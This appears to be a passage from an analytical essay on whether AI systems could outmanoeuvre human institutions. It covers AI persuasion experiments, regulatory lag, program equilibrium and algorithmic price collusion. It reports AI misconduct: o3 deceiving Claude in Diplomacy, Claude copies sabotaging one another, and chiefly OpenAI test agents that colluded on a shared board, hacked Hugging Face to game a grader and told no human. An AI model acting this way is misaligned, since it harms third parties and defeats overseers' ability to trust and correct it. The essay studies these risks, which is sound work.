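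Kokotajlo denies cherry-picking his cases, arguing that it would be a strange coincidence for three such conquerors to come from one small region at about the same time. But he did choose conquests that succeeded, and others failed. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Dividing people may not even benefit a conqueror. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, describes a model by Brenton Kenkel that challenges the assumption that a ruler collecting tribute gains when the subject groups fight each other, since groups at war have less to hand over.

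### AI at the negotiating table

The board game Diplomacy tests some of the skills that Kokotajlo has in mind. Seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nobody has to keep a promise. In 2022, Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 games online against people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues examined two dozen more games in 2024 and concluded that Cicero won mostly through better tactics and was still worse than people at deceiving and persuading.

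General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy too. The media company Every set several of them against each other in 2025, and OpenAI's o3 did best, largely by deceiving its rivals. In one game, o3 gained the support of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 by promising a four-way draw, which the rules didn't allow, and then eliminated Claude. This is an example of divide and conquer, but the victim was an AI system rather than a person. Diplomacy also differs from politics because every player has the same known goal and betrayal is almost compulsory, whereas people in politics often don't know what others want and must keep dealing with them afterwards.

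### AI against professional persuaders

The evidence on persuasion is much better, because researchers have tested AI on thousands of people. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) summarises an early study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that a single written message from a model moved people's views on policy by about 6 percentage points. Conversations now have a larger effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. Participants rated a proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI system or a human persuader.

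The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than a non-political chat did, while AI shifted them by about 13 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When an AI system and canvassers from a fundraising firm each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI increased the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

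The AI won by supplying more information rather than by cunning. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted its persuasive effect, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had already found that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

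Most of the persuasive effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This may not matter to a persuader who needs a result soon, but one who wants to stay in control of a country would have to keep persuading people.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

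All these people had agreed to talk with a persuader. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to influence people who are using it for something else. The researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

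Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single open conversation (0.36). In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, while the hidden campaign would have shifted it by about 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero.

The chatbot had few chances to persuade users covertly. Although the researchers added features to steer users towards economic topics, 40 per cent of the group never saw basic income mentioned. Those who did usually saw only a few sentences about it in a conversation about something else, and they weren't much more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

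A determined company could do more. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept their chatbot restrained and changed only its instructions, without training it to persuade. They also tested only one issue, though opinions on it should be easy to move. A shift of less than 1 point could decide a close election.

The experiment is more reassuring about elections than about small groups. Few people ask a chatbot about basic income, but members of a board might well ask one about next week's decision and get a long answer full of facts. Hackenburg's results suggest that such an answer could change their opinions. However, neither experiment tested whether AI could get a group to adopt something that most of its members opposed. Changing individual opinions is also not the same as controlling a government, where officials bargain, delay, go to court and replace one another.

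### Fake crowds

An influence campaign can also try to change what people think *others* believe. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, later published in *Science*) of groups of AI agents that cooperate and imitate human social behaviour. These agents could keep up false identities for months, join real communities and make a fringe opinion look popular. Such a swarm could produce the doubt that stopped the five colleagues, even if it persuaded nobody about the issue itself.

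This is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues write that the outcome is "not predetermined". There is some evidence that AI accounts can pass as people. In 2025 researchers at the University of Zurich admitted that they had secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum over several months. But accounts that pass as people may not change anyone's views. Gregory Eady and colleagues studied Russian influence accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election campaign and found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to them, with no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

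### Rival persuaders and growing distrust

If two rival parties have equally persuasive chatbots and every voter talks to both, neither party gains much. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the chatbots would gain power, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. An AI system with aims of its own would have the same power if both parties relied on copies of it.

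People may also learn to resist AI persuasion. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an American experiment in which the strongest warning that ChatGPT might be politically biased made a conversation with it 28 per cent less persuasive, so most of the effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive.

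Distrust makes it harder for people to act together. Ann, Ben and Cath can defy the instruction only if they believe each other. If they have learned that any message might be fake, they may ignore a genuine promise of support, which would suit someone who wanted to keep them divided.

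## How far do institutions lag behind AI, and does the lag matter?

A group can act too late even if nobody has divided or misled it. Technology changes faster than the law that governs it, which the legal scholar Gary Marchant calls the *pacing problem*. In a 2011 book he gave two reasons: legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that technology would stay the same, and legislatures, regulators and courts have become slower to adapt. A US law of 1986, for example, let the police read emails without a warrant once a provider had stored them for more than 180 days. Storage was expensive then, so an old message looked abandoned. Congress still hadn't changed the rule in 2010, when people kept years of correspondence online and a federal appeals court held that the constitution required a warrant.

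Acting early is difficult for a different reason, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. He advised choosing technologies and policies that are easy to reverse, because forecasts are often wrong.

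Bengio and colleagues describe a similar *evidence dilemma* for AI. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Early rules can also become outdated. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, presumes that a model is risky enough to need extra precautions if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers have since made models more capable by having them do more computing when they answer a question, which Bengio and colleagues think may make such thresholds less effective.

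### Where the time goes

Response lag is the time between a change in the world and an institution's effective response to it. The institution has to notice the change, decide what to do, put the decision into practice and enforce it. The AI Act had reached the last of these stages by August 2026:

| Milestone | Date | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission proposes the law | April 2021 | |
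| The law enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties begin for companies that make general-purpose models | August 2025 | 12 |
| The Commission can enforce those duties with fines | August 2026 | 12 |

The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The law came into force 20 months after ChatGPT's release, and the EU gained the power to fine after 44 months.

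Regulators struggle to notice new AI abilities because developers know much more than they do. According to Bengio and colleagues, companies often don't disclose their training data or internal test results, and they have more capable systems in-house than the public can use. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability. Even specialists find testing difficult. Kinniment and colleagues at METR warn in the title of their November update that the abilities they track are "getting harder to measure".

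Governments sometimes choose to hold back measures they have already approved. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) relays a Reuters report that an interagency committee had approved adding more than 100 companies to a US trade blacklist, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. The Commerce Department had published no additions since the previous October, reportedly because an official wanted to avoid raising tensions with China. A faster procedure wouldn't have helped. When officials want to move faster, they can cut delays considerably. The director of the CIA said in June that new purchasing rules had cut the time the agency needs to adopt new technology from nearly three years to about six months.

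### How much AI can change in the meantime

If a capability doubles every *T* months and the response takes *L* months, the capability grows meanwhile by a factor of

2^(L/T)

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that from 2019 to 2025, the length of software task that the best AI models could complete doubled about every seven months. At that rate, task length would grow roughly 48-fold (2^(39/7)) in the 39 months the AI Act took to get from proposal to entry into force. Measured to August 2026, when the Commission could first impose fines, the lag is 63 months and the growth is 512-fold.

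Faisal reported from METR's November update that the length of tasks AI models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If a new law took 39 months, task length would grow about 1,800-fold (2^(39/3.6)) in that time. Today's best models can finish tasks that take an expert about a working week, so models would by then finish tasks that take an expert some 35 years. Nobody could test models on tasks that long, and nobody should be confident that the trend will continue that far.

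The formula is also very sensitive to the doubling time. METR's "seven months" is rounded from 196 days, which would give 67-fold growth instead of 48-fold. The same study estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, which gives about 530-fold growth, and 89 days for models released since 2024, which gives about 10,000-fold. Any single growth figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of period to extrapolate.

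If METR overestimated every human completion time by half, the error would cancel out of the growth factor. But an error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time, and of the 31 tasks in that study that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by recruiting more skilled people for the harder tasks, though he couldn't test for this.

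Benchmarks also don't measure harm. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most jobs, unlike these tasks, involve other people and are not marked automatically.

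Harm may also increase in jumps. Suppose breaking into a hospital's network takes an expert 90 minutes. An AI system that can usually manage only one-hour tasks poses little threat to the hospital, but one that can manage two-hour tasks poses a serious threat, and the next five doublings in task length make little difference. A rule that the hospital must fix known security flaws doesn't need rewriting at each doubling, just as a speed limit doesn't when cars get faster. The lag matters most for rules that depend on technical details, like the AI Act's training threshold, and for dangers that no existing rule covers.

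### One objection in the Senate

On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the US Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board that could set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, objected, which was enough to block the bill because unanimous consent fails if any senator objects.

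Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that he would prefer a role for independent judges, and that a federal law should also deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. He was working on a different bill with senators from both parties. His objection kept Warner's bill, which was so new that it had no number, from passing by unanimous consent and skipping committee scrutiny and debate. By the ordinary route, the bill would have needed a majority in both houses, usually 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. On the same day, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, declined to commit to any legislation, and Trump said he trusted technology leaders to regulate themselves "because they're outstanding people." The bill would therefore probably have failed even without Cruz's objection.

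The House, the Senate and the president are *veto players*, whose agreement is needed to change a policy, although Congress can override a president's veto with two-thirds of each house. The political scientist George Tsebelis showed that adding a veto player can make policy harder to change but never easier. Suppose the law requires no safety review before an AI model's release. The House's ideal review is 20 days long, the Senate's 40 and the president's 10, and each will accept any length closer to its ideal than zero. The House then accepts anything under 40 days, the Senate anything under 80 and the president anything under 20, so without an override, a review must be shorter than 20 days to pass. If the president's ideal is two days, the limit falls to four. If it is zero, no review can pass. Adding a fourth body that wanted 30 days would make no difference, because it would accept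 any review that the other three all accept.

Policy change therefore depends on how attached the most reluctant player is to the existing policy and how far apart the players are. Tsebelis found support for this in Western European labour law, where coalition governments whose parties disagreed more passed fewer important laws.

The example also explains how Congress could agree on the danger and still do nothing, because the delay was in deciding how to respond. Warner said every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. But Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before November's election. Two weeks earlier, the Senate had blocked Republican John Kennedy's attempt to advance an AI "kill switch" bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US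 Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the autumn recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, as CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports. Senator Brian Schatz, Warner's co-sponsor, said the Senate should come back before the election if AI caused a catastrophe.

### Governments that already had the power to act

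The US executive moved much faster in June. Lau and colleagues describe how Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access. About two weeks later, Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a way round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic refused to withdraw the model voluntarily, so the administration imposed export controls on it and on the related Mythos 5. Because Anthropic could not identify foreign users in real time, it withdrew both models from everyone. By 30 June the government had lifted all the controls.

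Officials had at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get round the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. Members of Congress from both parties asked what the legal basis was, and a legal software company sued because its developers in Canada had lost access. Dean Ball, who had drafted the administration's AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the requirements for approval kept changing and were "always a secret, even to the administration itself". The government could act within days, but it had no published standard that a developer could follow or a court could apply, which suggests that speed wasn't the difficulty.

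The European Commission has such a standard in the AI Act. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of yearly worldwide sales. For OpenAI, the maximum fine would be about $800 million if sales continued at their second-quarter pace for a year. By October the Commission's AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents because it exempts research. In early December, five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the EU hadn't opened a formal case. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic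 replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The state took about four months to sue. At the latest rate, METR's measure would grow a little more than twofold in that time, compared with 1,800-fold in the time it would take to make another AI Act. The case could take years, but OpenAI and its competitors can react to the threat of damages long before a judgement.

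### A century of change in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that delays of this length could soon matter far more. By their estimate, human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while the effort AI systems could contribute has been growing roughly 25-fold a year. If AI's contribution grew to equal the human one, the total would be 13 times as large a year later at the same rates. Progress would rise by less, because discoveries get harder to find and many require slow experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think it plausible that AI would compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less.

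If technology advanced ten times as fast, over 32 years of progress at the ordinary pace would happen in the 39 months that the AI Act took. The 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother the president during the crisis, later wrote that they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

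The argument assumes that technology would speed up and institutions would not. However, many inventions reach people only through institutions. A new drug needs trials, and a new factory needs permits, builders and customers. If all of these stayed slow, much of the progress expected in the compressed century would be delayed too. Slow institutions would do less to delay inventions that a few people can use without permission, such as a new weapon or a new way of breaking into computers, so a slow society could face the dangers of new technology before it gets the benefits.

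### When institutions have been quick

The response to Covid-19 is the best evidence that institutions can hurry. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. Britain approved a vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, less than 11 months after the genome appeared. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. Decades of earlier research made this possible, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew that the vaccines worked. But the design took only days, and testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of the 11 months. A cleverer designer could have saved very little time, which supports the view that experiments and factories would slow down MacAskill and Moorhouse's century.

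Financial rescues have been faster still. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and 18 days later Congress approved $700 billion to support the financial system, even though the House had at first rejected the plan. In March 2023, US regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday and by Sunday evening had promised to protect all its depositors, using an emergency power that dated from 1991.

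In these cases hardly anyone doubted there was an emergency, and bodies with money and authority already existed. People disagree about whether AI is an emergency at all, and its abilities grow without a single day when everyone can see that something has broken. The rescues also came after damage had been done. By official counts, about 1.5 million people had died of Covid by the time Britain approved the vaccine. Responding quickly to a disaster is enough only if society can recover from it, and the researchers who worry most about losing control of AI think society might not recover from that.

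The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was over before any person could have stopped it. Within about half an hour, US share prices fell by some 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss, while trading programs rapidly sold to one another. A few shares changed hands for a penny. In the market where the fall began, prices started to recover after the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Regulators took about five weeks to approve a broader rule, but exchanges could then apply it within seconds. The rule stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes whenever their price moved by 10 per cent in five minutes.

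The halts also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, a later version of the rule triggered nearly 1,300 of them. Many stopped trading in funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders then had trouble working out what the funds were worth.

### Why some delay is deliberate

A faster legislature would not always be better. The 2008 rescue began as a three-page request from the Treasury that would have barred courts from reviewing how the Treasury Secretary used the money. After two weeks of argument, Congress passed a law that allowed court review and set up watchdogs to follow the spending. Hearings, second chambers and public comment periods let people who would be harmed by a mistake point it out beforehand. They also make rules hard to overturn, so companies can rely on them when making plans. In June, Anthropic had neither a chance to object beforehand nor stable rules to rely on.

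Slow procedure also protects against manipulation, so institutions that speed up to avoid being outpaced may become easier to outmanoeuvre. Whoever sets the agenda gets more of what they want if they can impose a deadline, and a legislature used to responding within days would be easy to hurry. It would also have to rely on whoever could supply an analysis that quickly, which might well be an AI company or its model.

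The case for delay is weaker when circumstances keep changing in the meantime. A veto normally preserves an arrangement that people know and have adapted to. When Cruz objected to Warner's bill, the law stayed the same, but the models the bill would have covered kept improving. The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls this *drift*, when a policy's effects change because its surroundings do, even if nobody amends it. For AI, making no decision can therefore have larger effects than most decisions would.

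### Rules that act before a legislature does

Institutions can decide carefully and still respond quickly if they make the decision in advance. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal civilian agencies 72 hours to fix the most dangerous flaws in their software, partly because AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. According to Lau and colleagues, the deadline applies when attackers can reach a flaw from the internet, are already exploiting it, could automate the attack, and would gain control of the system if they succeeded. Nobody has to debate each new flaw, and METR's measure grows by only about 2 per cent in 72 hours.

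Developers have made similar promises about their own models, which Bengio and colleagues call *if-then commitments*. If a model passes a certain danger level, the company must take precautions it has already specified. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until its safeguards were good enough. When OpenAI could not rule out such capabilities in August 2026, it slowed Astra down without a legislature having to act. But OpenAI sets the threshold, runs the tests and can rewrite the framework. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders have rarely checked whether developers follow these frameworks, and that companies kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

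Any automatic trigger will also produce false alarms. Suppose one model in 20 is dangerous, and a test catches 95 per cent of the dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it will flag about 48 dangerous ones and 95 safe ones, so about two pauses in three will be unnecessary. That may be worthwhile if a pause lasts two weeks and the danger is severe. If each pause lasts a year, companies will press for a weaker test.

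Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, can work without anyone specifying the danger in advance. Suppose a company's AI agents have a 10 per cent chance of doing £50 million of damage to other people, and a £2 million security system would cut that chance to 2 per cent. If the company must pay for all the damage, it would buy the system even if no regulator has heard of the risk, because the system lowers its expected damages bill by £4 million. If the company never has to pay for the damage, it has no financial reason to buy the system.

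This incentive fails when the damage is more than the company could pay. If it would go bankrupt after paying £20 million, the security system saves it only £1.6 million in expected costs, so it does better to take the risk. Bengio and colleagues add that victims may struggle to trace harm to a specific design choice, and that developers, businesses that build on their models and users may all share responsibility. Governments could require developers to carry insurance, as many do for nuclear power stations. That would make liability more effective against break-ins and fraud, but no insurer could pay for a disaster on the scale some AI researchers fear.

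## Do AI systems coordinate better than people do?

AI systems would have little chance against a much larger and richer society if they found it as hard to act together as rival companies and legislators do. Some researchers expect them to find it much easier. Copies of one model have the same habits and perhaps the same goals, and they can message each other in seconds at almost no cost. Because they are software, they might also be able to read each other's code and make promises they can't break.

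But copies of the same model can have conflicting goals if each wants its own task to succeed. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began locking one another out and sabotaging one another's work. Some groups eventually worked out what had happened, apologised and asked for a human to step in. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one copy winning by force or were still unsettled after four hours.

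Shared habits can hurt AI agents as well as help them. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them talk to each other, they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score.

### Promises written in code

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each side would like to promise "I will hold back if you do", but neither can see the other's decision before making its own. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how software could keep such a promise. Each player hands over a program that will decide for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. Take the two developers who get 4 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, while one that races alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. They play only once, and one of them submits this program:

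*If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, race.*

If the rival submits the same program, both hold back and get 4. If the rival submits anything else, the first program races, so the rival gets at most 1. Neither developer can gain by switching programs, so mutual restraint is stable even without a second round to punish cheating. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself.

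Reading code makes cooperation possible but not certain. If both developers submit a program that always races, each gets 1, and neither can do better by changing only its own program. Tennenholtz's program is also brittle, because a single extra space in the rival's code makes it race.

Caspar Oesterheld described a sturdier one in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). His program holds back, say, 1 per cent of the time whatever happens. Otherwise it simulates the rival's program and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one simulation hits the 1 per cent case and holds back. All the others then copy it. A rival that always races would get 5 one time in a hundred and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.04, when it could have had 4 by holding back.

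Today's AI models are poorly suited to making commitments by inspecting each other's code. A model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading them. Running a copy tells you more, but the model may behave differently depending on what else it has just read. A player also has to know that the code it inspected is the code that will act, and most leading developers keep their best models secret. People can already make binding conditional promises through contracts that courts enforce.

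### Why different systems might not collude

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could use even very capable AI systems safely by having them check one another. To deceive people together, the systems would have to recognise each other as allies, secretly agree on a plan, and trust every participant to stick to it. Developers can make this harder by training the systems in different ways, giving each a narrow task with no memory of earlier ones, limiting which others it can contact, and rewarding it for finding faults in the others' work.

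How well AI systems coordinate depends largely on how different they are from one another. Suppose ten AI reviewers check a piece of dangerous work, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping quiet about it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is still 90 per cent, so the nine extra reviewers do not make a report any more likely.

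Yudkowsky doubts that the approach would work for systems far above human level. *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that such systems could reach agreements by reasoning about each other's code, and that people couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably about that code. He expects twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with humanity. Today's models can't do anything like this, for the same reasons that program equilibrium is impractical. But Drexler's safeguards also work only if developers build varied systems and keep them apart.

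### The agents that found each other

In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a shared message board. Between 8 and 13 July they sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

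Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they aimed to fool the automatic grader into passing them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn more about the grader.

A hierarchy appeared within a day, although nobody had put any agent in charge. An agent whose budget was running out passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer divided the work into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer.

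The agents also invented small institutions. They named owners for shared resources and let others veto risky steps. One agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used, but when another had the same idea five hours later, the practice spread. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. In all, 19 agents sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

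Some experiments could ruin the chance of passing for the agent that ran them and would help only the others. Coordinators had recruiters look for agents that had almost used up their budgets, and the recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer replied that it had already lost its own chance of passing and that the result would help hundreds, and added "please honor commit". The reluctant agent noted that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but seems to have agreed.

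The volunteers often gave up little by making these sacrifices, because many of them expected to fail whatever they did. An agent with more to lose could be less willing to make a sacrifice. The agent that first proposed a certain kind of experiment backed out when its own turn came. It estimated that the risk to its task was more than 10 per cent and that the chance of the result mattering was less than 5 per cent.

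Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riding. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, while only 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. Nearly all of them therefore had something to gain, but Olson would still have expected many to wait for others to find the information.

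Training is a likely explanation. Will Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI believes its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work under a coordinating agent. If so, the agents had learned to take orders and followed them even from a stranger on a message board.

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them took part. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another kept attacking but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it should email a researcher for access to private data, and dropped the idea when a peer vetoed it as manipulation.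 Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

The agents also wasted a lot of effort, and the main coordinator reported "too many duplicate efforts". One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had overwritten shared work that it had asked everyone to leave alone.

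The agents' biggest failure was their shared, mistaken belief that the grader would also check how they had got their answers. Within hours they had answers it would have accepted, but they spent the next few days trying to get round a check that didn't exist. According to MINT, a research group that publishes a digest of AI news, OpenAI's report concluded that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

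### How much the incident shows

In issue 471 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark concludes that AI systems coordinate much better and move much faster than humans. He worries most about how readily the agents communicated and made sacrifices for one another, which he thinks would make them a frightening opponent.

Cotra, whom Clark quotes, wrote that the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She explains why in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*. Earlier cheating usually involved one agent taking a shortcut that brought a benefit within minutes or hours. These agents pursued projects for days, built up abilities that might be useful later, and made progress that depended on some of them accepting losses. She found it reassuring that they hardly thought about people, and made so little effort to hide that OpenAI soon caught a later group. But she suspects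 that this depended on the situation, and that they might have tried just as hard to fool a human if they had expected one to check their work.

Clark's comparison with people is less well supported than his description of the agents, because nobody has put 1,200 people in the same position. Strangers can organise quickly too. In April 2017 Reddit opened a blank canvas on which each user could colour one tile every few minutes. In three days more than a million people placed about 16 million tiles, forming factions, drawing up plans, negotiating borders and raiding one another's pictures. People also die for their comrades in war. The agents' unanimity is harder to match, because in a group of 1,200 people planning a crime, somebody would probably have told the police.

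The agents may have been unanimous more because they were near-copies of one another than because they cooperated well. About 95 per cent of them ran on a single unreleased OpenAI model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, and all had the same kind of task. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, said of such similar minds that "it's like one guy, really". Anderson also points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so any agents with stronger scruples were probably not on it.

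The investigators had limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, used records that the company supplied, and relied heavily on AI to read them. They couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had closed off access to it. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although the investigators say it made no undisclosed cuts that were important to their conclusions. They didn't examine events after 13 July, including the agents' later break-in to part of OpenAI's own network.

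A smaller incident suggests the behaviour isn't limited to OpenAI's models. Anderson reports that AISI found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs.

### Prices, fish and names

Pricing software shows that systems can coordinate without shared goals or communication. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices for competing simulated firms, instructing them only to earn as much as possible. If the firms would earn £100 by competing and £200 in a perfect cartel, pairs of programs typically earned between £170 and £190. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The same threat of punishment can keep people cooperating in a repeated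 prisoner's dilemma. Adding more firms weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. A petrol station that changed its price ten times a day would take 137 years to complete 500,000 rounds. Language models need far fewer, because their training has already covered cartels. When Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game with a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

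Real markets provide some support. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Their evidence is indirect, because they couldn't see which stations used the software and had to infer it from sudden changes typical of software, such as more frequent and faster price adjustments. In the first version of their paper, from 2020, they found that in areas with two stations, profit margins did not change when only one adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent when both did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted it, which fits the idea that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

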